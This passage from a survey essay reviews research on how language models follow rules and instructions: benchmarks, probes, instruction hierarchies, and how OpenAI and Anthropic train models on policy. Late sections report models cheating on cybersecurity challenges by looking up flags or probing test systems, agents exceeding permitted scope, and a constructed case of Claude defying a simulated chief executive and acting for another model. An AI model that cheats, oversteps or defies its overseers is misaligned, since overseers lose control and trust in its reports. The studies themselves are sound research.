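steps without a mistake. That is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) goes further and removes the history altogether. A program split the Tower of Hanoi into single moves and called the model for one move at a time, repeating each call until one answer led all others by a set number of votes. If single answers are right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, a lead of three votes leaves about one error in a million moves, and a lead of four about one in 100 million. The system made over a million moves without a mistake, using fairly small models that don't write long chains of thought. The models could apply the rule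 to one position at a time very reliably, but the program kept track of the position and decided when to ask again.

Voting works only if the errors differ from one attempt to the next. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) supplied the strategy for both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and measured the error rate at each move separately. With up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% at every Hanoi move. In large Checker Jumping puzzles, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got most moves right nearly every time but got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time. More votes didn't help on those moves because each model kept choosing the same wrong answer.

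Someone who applies a rule but is sometimes careless should make mistakes in different places each time. A model that repeatedly gets the same position wrong, even with the rule in its prompt, is probably not applying the rule the same way to every position. The hard moves also differed a lot between models, so the puzzle alone didn't make them hard. Asking for the next eight moves instead of one made the hardest moves easier. With this change and a more elaborate vote, GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 counters on each side, which take 323 moves.

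### Proposing a rule, and finding it in a rulebook

Models can also be better at proposing rules than at applying them. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, showed models a few inputs and outputs and asked for the rule connecting them. The models did well when a separate program applied the proposed rules and reported the failures. When the models had to apply the rules themselves, they often gave answers that contradicted the rule they had proposed. The study tested 2023 models, but Barman and colleagues found a smaller version of the same gap with the word problems.

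Real rulebooks add another difficulty because most of their rules don't apply to the case at hand. In *RuleWeaver*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a shop that refunds items within seven days but not if the customer has opened them, unless they are defective. Their benchmark has 96 questions, each about an invented situation that requires five rules from a pool of 200. A model has to cite the rules it uses and explain how they lead to its conclusion. Another model scores the answer out of 100, and its scores agreed fairly well with human scores.

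The best average was 53.83, by GPT-5.5, when all five rules came from the same kind of document. When they came from different kinds, Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 50.27. Yu and colleagues sorted the mistakes of all 11 models into types, and most answers contained several:

| Type of error | Share of all answers | Share of answers citing all five rules |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to connect the steps | 86.7% | 74.9% |
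| Missing a relevant rule | 72.2% | – |
| Mishandling exceptions or conflicts | 69.5% | 57.0% |
| Wrong final conclusion | 64.2% | 66.3% |
| Misapplying a cited rule | 54.9% | 65.6% |

Answers that cited all five rules still misapplied at least one about two-thirds of the time, so finding the rules was not the only difficulty. Of the six kinds of complication added to the rules, exceptions were the hardest for the models. Scores also fell from 68.1 to 31.2 as the longest chain of dependent steps grew from two to four.

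The marking is harsh, though, because it gives no partial credit within a category and compares each answer with one reference chain of reasoning. The models scored only 14.2% for matching that chain, and some may have lost marks for not writing down a step they had taken. Yu and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning modes where they could, which probably lowered scores on the questions that need several steps.

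Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, built a pool of 4.94 million rules that contradict common sense, such as a rule that entering a forest sets you on fire, so a model can't answer from what it already knows about forests. Training a model to search the rules again before each new step raised average accuracy by up to 19 percentage points, so some of the model's errors came from using rules it had found for an earlier step.

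### Proofs that a computer checks

Models can now produce very long mathematical proofs without an invalid step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. He found the proof with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step against fixed rules of logic. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

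Every step of the proof fits the rules of Lean's logic, but this doesn't show that those rules guided Claude, because the checker rejects any invalid step and the model can try again. If a model wrote one invalid line in a million and had no checker, 17 million lines would contain about 17 errors, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 24 million. With a checker, even a model that makes errors fairly often can produce a perfect proof of this length. Similarly, a program that refused illegal moves in the Tower of Hanoi would produce error-free records even if the model kept attempting such moves.

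But a checker can't find a proof. There are so many possible next lines that random attempts would almost never succeed, so Claude must have proposed valid and useful steps far more often than chance. It has clearly learned a great deal about what follows from what. The proof doesn't show whether that knowledge consists of a few general rules or, as in Othello-GPT, very many local patterns. To find out, researchers would have to look inside the model, or test it without the checker on unfamiliar logical systems.

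A proof also doesn't have to show how somebody found the result. Mathematicians often guess a result and prove it later, which doesn't make the proof any weaker. Similarly, the 30-day limit may fully justify refusing a refund even if the model refused because the message resembled others. Lean can confirm that the reasons in a proof support its conclusion, but not that those reasons led the model to it.

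## Instructions whose fulfilment a program can check

Lean can check a proof because its logic has exact rules. Most requests to a chatbot have no such rules, since people can disagree about whether a reply is funny or thorough enough. A request to avoid commas is an exception, because a one-line program can check for them.

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues at Google, 2023) introduced IFEval, which became the most popular test of whether models follow instructions that a program can check. Its 541 prompts cover 25 types of instruction, such as keeping to a word limit, avoiding certain words or replying in capital letters. Until then, researchers had mostly relied on human judges, who are slow and expensive, or on another language model, whose ratings could be wrong.

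Zhou and colleagues added one to three random instructions to ordinary requests. They used a language model to find illogical combinations and reword the rest, then edited the prompts by hand. Without the rewording, a model might do well only on one familiar phrasing of an instruction.

### One prompt and its checker

One IFEval prompt asks for a haiku about a lion that includes the keywords "forests" and "riddle" and has no commas. Suppose a model replies, "Gold eyes in forests / the lion keeps its riddle / beneath a still mane". The checker has a separate function for each type of instruction. The keyword function searches the reply for "forests" and "riddle" and finds both. The comma function searches for a comma and finds none. The model therefore gets credit for following both instructions and for the whole prompt.

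Suppose the model puts "Sure, here is your haiku:" on a line above the poem. The comma after "Sure" breaks the second instruction, so under the strict score the model gets one out of two and no credit for the prompt. For the loose score, the checker also tries versions of the reply that leave out the first line, the last line, the asterisks that mark bold text, or any combination of these. A pass on any version counts, so the haiku passes once its introduction is removed. The loose score can also be wrong, because a reply slightly over a word limit can pass once it loses a line.

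In November 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions by the strict score and followed every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts. Google's PaLM 2 S followed 55.8% of the instructions and followed every instruction in 43.1% of the prompts.

A pass shows only that the reply fits the instructions the program checks. The checker for this prompt doesn't count syllables or check for a lion, so "forests riddle" would pass. A stricter checker could fix that, but the reply alone doesn't show why the commas are missing. A haiku rarely needs a comma, so a model that ignored the instruction to avoid them would often pass too.

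Comparing replies to the same requests with and without an instruction shows how much of the compliance the instruction causes. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) reports this comparison for format instructions on four fairly small models. About 10% of replies complied without the instruction, and between 60% and 90% did with it, depending on the model. The instruction therefore caused most of the compliance, but the comparison doesn't show how. A model told to avoid commas might make them less probable at every step, or it might settle on short lines that rarely need them, and the checking program would give both the same score.

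### New instructions and longer lists

IFEval stopped separating good models from mediocre ones fairly quickly. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues reported in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) that even some models with 2 billion weights scored above 80%. They suspected that developers had trained their models on the same 25 types of instruction, so they wrote IFBench, which has 58 new ones. One is to write twice as many statements as questions. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

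That gap is decent evidence that high IFEval scores reflected practice with particular instructions more than a general ability to follow instructions. But the new instructions are also harder, since many require counting or exact copying, and this must explain part of the gap. Even a person who can easily avoid commas might lose track of the ratio of statements to questions.

Pyatkin and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training a model themselves, using reinforcement learning that rewarded replies for passing the checks. Many instructions contain a number, such as the limit in "at most N sentences". The team trained one copy of the model with numbers from a different range than the test used (for this instruction, 20 to 40 in training and 1 to 20 in the test). This copy consistently scored lower than one trained on the test range. A model that had learned the rule for any N should have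 done equally well, so what this copy learned was partly tied to the numbers used in training. Training on a wider range that included the test range worked about as well as training on the test range itself, and often better.

The same kind of training raised the score of Tülu 3, a model with 8 billion weights, from 82.4% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 28.9% to about 45% on IFBench. It also made models more likely to put an instruction ahead of the request when the two conflicted. If a user asks for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, most models write a usable recipe and repeat some words, while models with this training tend to obey the restriction and write a worse recipe. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat quality, the score of one version of Tülu fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Reinforcement learning had made the checker's rules guide the model more strongly, but had made the rest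 of the reply somewhat worse.

Both tests remain in use. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports them side by side, and *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) extends the method to images and to Chinese. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) uses instructions that go against habits models pick up in training. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 on it and GPT-5 scored 73.7, both at their high reasoning settings. The leading models of late 2026 may well do better than these 2025 scores.

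Real prompts often contain far more than three instructions. AgentIF, a test for models that work as agents, averages 11.9 per prompt, according to *Instructions are all you need* (2025). Long lists are hard to follow in full even if the error rate per instruction stays constant. At GPT-4's rate of 83.6%, a model would follow all of five instructions 41% of the time and all of twelve 12% of the time, if its errors were independent. Measured results are at least as bad. Pyatkin and colleagues collected replies from five models to prompts with up to five instructions. The share of replies that followed every instruction ranged from 6% for Llama 3 8B to 26% for a Qwen model with 72 billion weights.

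To show that instructions interfere with one another, researchers would have to find that the success rate for a single instruction drops when others are added. Assuming that failures are independent could also be too pessimistic. If a model's failures cluster in a few difficult prompts, it will follow every instruction in a long list more often than this calculation predicts.

Instructions can also depend on each other. ComplexBench, another test, includes instructions that apply only under some condition or only after an earlier step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet satisfied 90.6% of instructions on IFEval but 69.8% on ComplexBench. Part of this drop comes from ComplexBench's scoring, since a model that fails one instruction also fails every instruction that depends on it.

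### Predicting compliance before the reply

If models have a general internal state of "following the instruction", a probe should be able to detect it. In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) looked for this state in the activations a model computes before it writes anything. Their probe predicted whether the reply would comply.

They then tested the probe on tasks and kinds of instruction that it had not seen in training. On new tasks, it ranked a compliant case above a non-compliant one with a probability of 0.74 to 0.88. On new kinds of instruction, its rankings were close to chance. So a probe trained on keyword instructions for essays and emails might work for keyword instructions in a poem, but would be little help with a limit on the number of sentences.

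Steering the models by pushing their activations along the probe's direction made them comply slightly more often than random changes did, without making the replies worse. When Heo and colleagues varied the prompts, they found that the direction tracked the phrasing of the prompt more closely than the difficulty of the task or of the instruction.

I think these results are evidence against the direction representing a rule, or even a general intention to obey. The probe may predict whether the model will comply by picking up signs that the instruction is of a familiar kind and clearly worded. Steering would then work a little because it gives the model activations like those a clearer prompt would have produced.

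Simple features of a prompt can sometimes also predict success. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which also trains probes on activations from before the answer, therefore includes a baseline that uses only the number of words in the prompt. A probe's success is only weak evidence about the model's internal state unless the probe beats such baselines.

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, also found little sign of a general signal. They tested three small models on nine tasks, ranging from writing a sentence of a set number of characters to writing a positive review. On Llama 3.1 8B, one probe trained on all nine tasks was right 72% of the time, modestly below the 76% average for nine probes each trained on a single task. A probe for one task usually did poorly on the others, apart from a few related ones, which is better evidence against a general signal. Rocchetti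 and Ferrara conclude that models coordinate many separate skills and have no single mechanism that checks constraints.

Rocchetti and Ferrara's other main finding is that their probes did no better than chance until the reply began, then quickly became accurate. They infer that models monitor compliance while they write but don't plan it beforehand. The finding seems to contradict Heo and colleagues.

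The experiment's design explains this result without any such conclusion. The researchers took replies from a fixed collection, supplied by other language models and existing bodies of text, and fed them to the model after the prompts. Half of the replies were wrong. Activations from before the reply depend only on the prompt, so they can't reveal whether the researchers are about to insert a right reply or a wrong one. Heo and colleagues, by contrast, were predicting what the model itself would write. The probe's accuracy after the reply appears doesn't establish monitoring either. A probe can do well on "include the word *house*" by detecting that the word has appeared, whether or not the model compares this with the instruction.

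### Vectors for single instructions

Stolfo and colleagues looked for the content of each instruction separately. They took requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" and recorded a model's activations at the last token, first for the plain request (x) and then for the same request with an instruction to answer in JSON, a format for structured data (x⁺). The average difference over N requests gives a vector for the instruction:

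v = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ)

The subject of the request mostly cancels out, leaving what the instruction added. The researchers then scaled the vector and added it at one layer while the model answered new requests that didn't mention JSON.

Steering raised compliance with the format instructions from about 10% to about 30% when the prompt did not include the written instruction. When the prompt did include it, steering noticeably improved compliance in two of the four models. The researchers could also steer for format and length at once. Vectors from an instruction-tuned model also worked in the same model before tuning.

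A vector that makes a model write JSON without being asked carries some information about the instruction. But 30% is well below the 60% to 90% that the written instruction achieves, so the vector captures only part of the instruction's effect. The words that each vector makes more likely give a rough idea of its content. For the JSON vector, these include an opening brace and the word "json". For the vector for answering in Urdu, they include "Pakistan" and "Islam", which suggests that it contains associations with Urdu as well as, or instead of, a requirement to use it.

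The difference between pushing a model toward a kind of output and the model applying a rule is clearest with length instructions. "At most three sentences" sets an exact limit, and applying it as a rule requires keeping count in some way. Stolfo and colleagues controlled length by making a steering vector larger or smaller. A vector that makes replies shorter in general would raise compliance with the limit, even if nothing in it represented the number three.

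Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, come closer to finding an instruction represented inside the model. They used pairs of tasks that share the same input. In one pair, the model receives an animal's name and must say either what colour the animal typically is or whether it can fly. They recorded the activations at the end of the instruction, before the model had read the animal's name. They then ran the model again with a meaningless token in place of the instruction, and copied the recorded activations into that token's position.

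Copying the activations moved the correct answer up the model's ranking of possible next words, so they contained usable information about which task to do. Copying them at two layers together often had a larger effect than the sum of the two separate effects. The researchers also reworded each instruction in 200 ways and found that the activations still clustered by task. They conclude that these instruction vectors select which pathway the later layers use to process the input. A model without instruction tuning forms similar vectors, but they can't select a pathway until the model has been tuned.

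The rewordings make it unlikely that these vectors only signal good phrasing, which is the main worry about the direction that Heo and colleagues found. The vectors exist before the input arrives, and copying them can determine what a model does with that input. This meets much of the requirement for an instruction to guide a model in the sense used here. However, the study used OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and its results may not extend to instructions like "no commas", which has to hold for every token of a long reply, whereas "say whether this animal can fly" calls for a one-word answer.

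### Reasoning first can lower compliance

One might expect a model to follow instructions better if it thinks about them first. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, found the opposite when they asked models to reason step by step before answering. On IFEval, 13 of 14 models complied less often. On ComplexBench all of them did. The table gives the percentage of IFEval instructions that five of the models followed, by the loose score. In the last column, the model also had to review its reasoning and its draft answer:

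| Model | Answer only | Chain of thought | Chain of thought and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 92.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 74.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 34.9 |

The size of the effect varies widely, and for Claude it is tiny. A later version of *When Thinking Fails* covers more than 20 models and reports the same pattern. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, by Fu, Li and colleagues, reports something similar in mathematics, where the models that reasoned best often followed instructions less well.

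Li and colleagues went through the IFEval replies by hand to see what reasoning had changed. It tended to help with structure, such as producing valid JSON, and with unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It tended to hurt when the model focused on planning the content and missed a simple length limit. It also led models to make additions, presumably to be helpful, such as an English translation in a reply that was supposed to be entirely in another language.

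Li and colleagues propose an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. They found that while the model wrote its answer, its attention to the words of the instruction was lower after a chain of thought. This fits the cases of forgotten limits, but it is weak evidence about the cause. A model divides a fixed total of attention among all the tokens before it, and a chain of thought can add hundreds, so some of the drop would probably occur even if it did not reduce compliance. They did not test whether restoring the attention would restore compliance.

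The results for reviewing a draft also suggest that reasoning isn't harmful in itself. Qwen2.5 7B did considerably better with a chain of thought and a review than with no reasoning. What a model reasons about probably matters more than whether it reasons. The smallest Llama model got even worse when it reviewed its work, perhaps because it was no better at spotting violations than at avoiding them. Another remedy, training a classifier to decide which prompts call for reasoning, recovered about two-thirds of what Llama 3 8B had lost.

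### Instructions about the reasoning itself

Users can also give instructions about how a model should write its chain of thought. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combined 300 questions, mainly from mathematics and science, with six types of instruction, such as reasoning in a particular language or without commas. It tested six open reasoning models and, for comparison, gave them the same instructions for their final answers. On average, the models followed the instructions in 15.6% of their chains of thought and 57.3% of their final answers.

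In a typical failure, DeepSeek-R1 was asked to add 10 and 5 while reasoning in fewer than five words, and it exceeded the limit by first restating the instruction. All six models scored zero when they had to reason in JSON or in capital letters. But DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the language the prompt asked for, so models can control some features of their reasoning text.

Kwon and colleagues set each word limit so that about 20% of a model's ordinary chains of thought would already fall within it. A model could therefore ignore the instruction completely and still score about 20%. This is accidental compliance again, but here the researchers know roughly how much of it to expect.

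Further studies with more recent models gave the same general result. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported on 13 models, and none of the leading ones followed instructions about their reasoning more than 15.4% of the time. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, who did this work with OpenAI, report in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% of the time in its final output. OpenAI regards the low scores as good news because people who monitor a model's reasoning for misbehaviour don't want the model to be able to disguise that reasoning.

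The models often noted in their chain of thought that they were breaking an instruction and then kept breaking it, so they had not misunderstood it. A model that can state a rule and recognise a violation evidently represents the rule in some form, but here the rule doesn't guide the text the model is writing. Native speakers, on Chomsky's account, do the reverse and follow rules of grammar that they can't put into words.

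Training is a plausible cause of models' poor control over their reasoning. Reinforcement learning for reasoning mostly rewards the final result, so it does little to encourage models to follow instructions about how they reason. In one small model that OpenAI examined, compliance fell to less than a tenth of its original level during such training. Other training can improve compliance, but only to a limited extent. Kwon and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model on examples of compliant reasoning, which raised its score from 11% to 27%. OpenAI says it doesn't yet understand why control is so low or whether it will stay that way.

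A request to reason without commas affects only the surface of the text. In *Compliance versus Sensibility*, Tan, Valentino and colleagues (2026) instead told models to use a kind of reasoning that doesn't suit the task. Deduction works out what follows from given premises, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation of an observation. A model might, for instance, be given premises that settle the answer but be told to reason by induction.

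The models tended to disregard the instruction and use the kind of reasoning that suited the task. Even when they did use the unsuitable kind, their answers were often still accurate. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models, especially the larger ones, relied on knowledge stored in their weights. If that is right, the written reasoning can't have contributed much to those answers.

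Models were also much less confident when the instruction clashed with the task, so the instruction had some effect even though they mostly didn't follow it. Probes could identify the type of reasoning from the middle and late layers, but they may have been detecting the format of the task instead. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports that such probes can do this. Steering the models towards the instruction raised compliance by up to 29%.

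It isn't obvious that a model should comply in these cases. Deduction is the right method when the premises settle the answer, and a competent person given the same instruction might ignore it or ask whether it was a mistake. The low compliance could mean that the models were following a different rule, such as "use the method that fits the problem". It could equally mean that they reproduced the kind of reasoning that usually accompanies such problems in their training text.

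## Developers' rules of conduct and conflicting instructions

In commercial use, a model may get instructions from several parties at once, and those instructions can conflict. The developer trains the model to follow certain policies. An operator, a business that builds a product on the model, writes a system message that the model reads before the conversation starts. The user then types a request. Developers train models to resolve conflicts by ranking the developer's policy above the operator's instructions, and the operator's instructions above the user's.

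OpenAI put this ranking in its Model Spec, a public document first released in 2024 on how its models should behave. Anthropic's equivalent, Claude's constitution, ranks the parties in the same order but less strictly, since an operator may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against them.

The priority rule is a good test case because it ranks conflicting instructions by who gave them, not by what they ask for. A model should follow or disregard the same request depending on its source, so it can't comply with the rule just by having learned what a good reply looks like.

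### English or French

Suppose the operator's system message requires the entire response to be in English. A user asks for an email telling a boss that he is quitting, written entirely in French. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides the model's job into stages. The model has to identify the instructions, which here are to write the email, to use English and to use French. Then it has to work out which are active. If I is the set of all instructions in the conversation, the active set is

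A = I \ {i : some j in I conflicts with i and comes from a higher-ranking source}

The English instruction conflicts with the French one and outranks it, so the French one no longer applies. Nothing conflicts with the request for an email. The model then has to write the email in English, and it could still fail at this step by switching to French.

Taken literally, the formula has a gap, because it lets a higher-ranking instruction cancel a conflicting lower-ranking one even if the higher-ranking one has itself been cancelled. Suppose the developer's policy forbids a model to deny being an AI, an operator tells it to claim to be human, and a user asks it to answer truthfully. The policy cancels the operator's instruction, but the operator's instruction still cancels the user's. To avoid this, a model would need to work from the top down and ignore instructions that have already been cancelled.

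When an operator requires English and a user asks for an email in French, a model that writes in English may be following the rule that operators take priority, or it may just be in the habit of writing in English. Researchers can tell these apart by swapping the instructions, so that the operator requires French and the user asks for English. A model that follows the rule will then write in French rather than keep to English out of habit.

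### How often the higher instruction won

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this test in both directions, using 100 writing tasks and six pairs of incompatible format instructions, for a total of 1,200 prompts. The pairs included English or French, capitals or lower case, and at least 300 words or fewer than 50. A program checked the replies, and those that mixed the languages or added a translation counted as following neither instruction.

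The table gives the percentage of replies that complied when there was only one instruction, and the percentage that followed only the higher-ranking one when there were two. In the last column, the researchers labelled the two instructions "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and told the model in the user's message which should win:

| Model | One instruction | Conflict, system over user | Conflict, labelled |
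|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 75.1 |

When instructions conflicted, models followed the higher-priority one between 9.6% and 45.8% of the time, averaged over several set-ups and wordings. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message helped most models, but even GPT-4o reached only 63.8%.

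These scores are lower than they look, because a model that always wrote in English, whoever asked for it, would still follow the higher instruction in half of the language tests. Among replies that followed exactly one of the two instructions, GPT-4o mini followed the system message 47.5% of the time, Claude 23.6% and Qwen 14.4%. GPT-4o mini's rate is about what a model that ignored rank would get. Claude and Qwen were well below that, so they weren't ignoring the source of the instructions. Their behaviour fits a different rule, something like "do what the latest message asks".

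Most of these models could apply a priority rule fairly well when labels in the prompt made the ranking explicit. Without the labels, the same guidance got Claude only to 45.0%. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports a similar finding from another test, where stating the hierarchy in the prompt helped little. The models seem not to have firmly associated the system message with a higher rank.

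The models' replies also rarely mentioned the conflict. The share that did ranged from 0.1% for Qwen to 20.3% for Llama 3.1 70B, and even those replies didn't always follow the higher-priority instruction. When Llama 3.1 70B mentioned a conflict, it followed the higher-priority instruction 30.7% of the time and the lower-priority one 37.7%. GPT-4o followed the user's instruction in only 0.7% of the replies that mentioned a conflict, which Geng and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's training on the hierarchy, but it followed neither instruction in about half of them.

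In a later version of the study, Geng and colleagues put both instructions in the user's message and attributed them to sources of different standing. The table shows how often three models chose the instruction with more standing, again counting only replies that followed exactly one:

| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* article over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
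| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.4 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 77.8 |

The researchers conclude that models pick up social hierarchies from ordinary text, and that these hierarchies influence the models more than the roles added in later training. This seems right for consensus, where an instruction is backed by, say, 90% of experts. The evidence on authority and expertise is more mixed. Claude's scores rose but stayed below 50%, so it apparently sided with the intern against the CEO about two times in three, which is hard to reconcile with a learned respect for bosses.

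### Training on conflicts

All six models date from 2024, and developers have since trained models specifically on conflicting instructions. It is hard to get a model to learn which instructions take priority rather than just the training examples. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of conflict and tested it on the other two, the gains were inconsistent. A model that had learned that the system message outranks the user's should apply that ranking whether the conflict is over capital letters or word counts.

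*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains a model to reason about the ranking of instructions. Claude 4 Sonnet rewrote half the user prompts in the training set so that they conflicted with the system prompt. The model in training could then earn its reward only by working out how the two prompts were related. It also had to keep helping with the parts of a request that didn't conflict, since refusing everything would be an easy way to avoid disobeying the operator.

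*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) points to a gap in the training material. Existing sets mostly leave out conflicts between two whole tasks, such as a system message asking for a translation and a user asking for a poem. The study trains one version of a model on 9,544 examples of this kind alone, then tests it on conflicts it hasn't seen, including malicious instructions hidden in text that a tool returns. This is the right sort of out-of-distribution test. It also corrects for plain inability by measuring

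conflict resistance = score with a conflict / score without one

On this measure GPT-4o would get 47.0/90.8, or 0.52, in the test by Geng and colleagues, and Llama 3.1 70B would get 0.16.

Later models still differ in which instructions they favour and how strongly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares eight of them and finds that some favour the system message, some favour the user, and others are unaffected by the source of an instruction. In Google's Gemma 4 family, larger models favour the system message more strongly.

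The same study examined the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which usually follows the user when the user's instructions conflict with the system message. A probe could predict from these activations which instruction the model would follow. Steering the model along a direction averaged over several separate conflicts raised compliance with the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%. Directions chosen mainly because they separated the pooled data well did not give comparable control. The causal test covered one model and four conflicts.

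A signal that predicts which instruction the model will follow is not the same as a rule about which it should follow, so this does not show that the model represents a priority rule but usually overrides it. Steering can also raise compliance without strengthening such a rule. *Who is In Charge?* reports that steering vectors meant to strengthen the system message's authority instead boosted whichever instruction the model already seemed to prefer, and that random vectors raised compliance too.

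### Citing a policy or exercising judgement

A model can't resolve conflicting instructions by ranking them unless it also knows what the developer's policy requires. OpenAI and Anthropic have argued for rather different ways of teaching models this.

OpenAI introduced a training method called deliberative alignment in December 2024. A model receives a request and the relevant policy, and writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy before it answers. A second model, which also has the policy, grades the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the policy without seeing it. Finally, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that comply with the policy.

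The argument for teaching a model written rules is that a model trained only on examples of good and bad replies has to guess the rule behind them. A model that has learned the rule itself can reason about cases that the examples didn't cover. People can also compare its answers with the published text.

Anthropic takes a different approach in the constitution it published in January 2026. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons, but mostly explains its reasons and asks Claude to use judgement. Anthropic grants that rules are more predictable and that it is harder to argue a model out of following them. But it objects that rules fail in situations nobody foresaw, and that training a model on a narrow rule may affect its behaviour more widely. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this does the person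 no good, might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping.

The two approaches overlap more than this suggests, because OpenAI also gives reasons for many of its rules and leaves plenty to judgement. Each has a weakness. A model trained to reason about a policy can learn to recite it without applying it in every case. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in such models to the base model, the network before that training. If this is right, behaviour learned earlier can persist even when the model reasons about policy.

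The trouble with letting a model use judgement is that it may defy the people in charge. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude flagged that a new Anthropic model appeared to have failed a safety test. A simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive told it to drop the matter, but Claude kept raising the alarm and helped an employee blow the whistle. Some readers will admire this, but the same freedom also allows worse behaviour. Anthropic has published case studies of agents that acted on motives of their own against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. Because researchers constructed the whistleblowing scenario, it is weak evidence of how often Claude would do this in ordinary use.

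### Whether the policy moved the decision

A model trained by deliberative alignment may cite the right policy when it refuses a request, yet refuse for unrelated reasons. Claude learned to add and to explain addition separately, and a model could likewise learn to refuse requests and to cite policies separately. Rewarding compliant answers doesn't rule this out, because an answer gets the same reward whichever process produced it. Researchers can't test for it simply by deleting the policy from the prompt, because the policy is no longer there after training.

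Researchers can delete or alter rules in the prompt. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges under three versions of the prompt. Each challenge required the model to find a hidden string of characters called a flag. The first prompt had no instruction against cheating. The second told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to look up the answer online. The third and harshest listed forbidden acts and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

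The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, so the rule clearly influenced what the models did. Some of the original 33.0% was arguably not rule-breaking, since nobody had yet told the models not to search for published solutions. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating under the harshest prompt. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the systems that ran the test. Four models cheated more when warned, but this may be noise, because the total of 1,518 runs works out at one run per model, challenge and prompt, or 23 runs for each model under a given prompt.

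Rewording conflicting instructions without changing their order of priority should not change which one a model follows, but in *Control Illusion* it often did. When Geng and colleagues replaced the short instructions with long, chatty versions that asked for the same things, the rate at which Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the higher-priority instruction rose from 20.3% to 41.0%, while GPT-4o's fell from 47.0% to 35.8%. Both models still followed single instructions about 80% of the time or more, so the rewording affected how they prioritised instructions more than their ability to follow them.

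Another test is whether one written policy leads different models to the same decision. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 generated scenarios that force a choice between two values, such as a business's profits and fairness to its customers. Where the models disagreed strongly, violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as common as elsewhere. Model families also differed systematically in which values they prioritised.

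The study treats disagreement as a sign of flaws in the specification, such as contradictory principles or ambiguous wording. This seems mostly right, though it makes it less clear what counts as a "violation". If two principles conflict, any answer will breach one of them, which probably accounts for part of the increase. A model can then accurately quote a principle to support whatever it does, but something other than the text must have settled the choice, perhaps the leanings that the study calls character.

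### Rule-breaking by agents

Agents provide a harder test, because breaking a rule can help them finish a task. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported on cheating in its cybersecurity tests. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. Another model checked the transcripts and may have missed some cases, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds.

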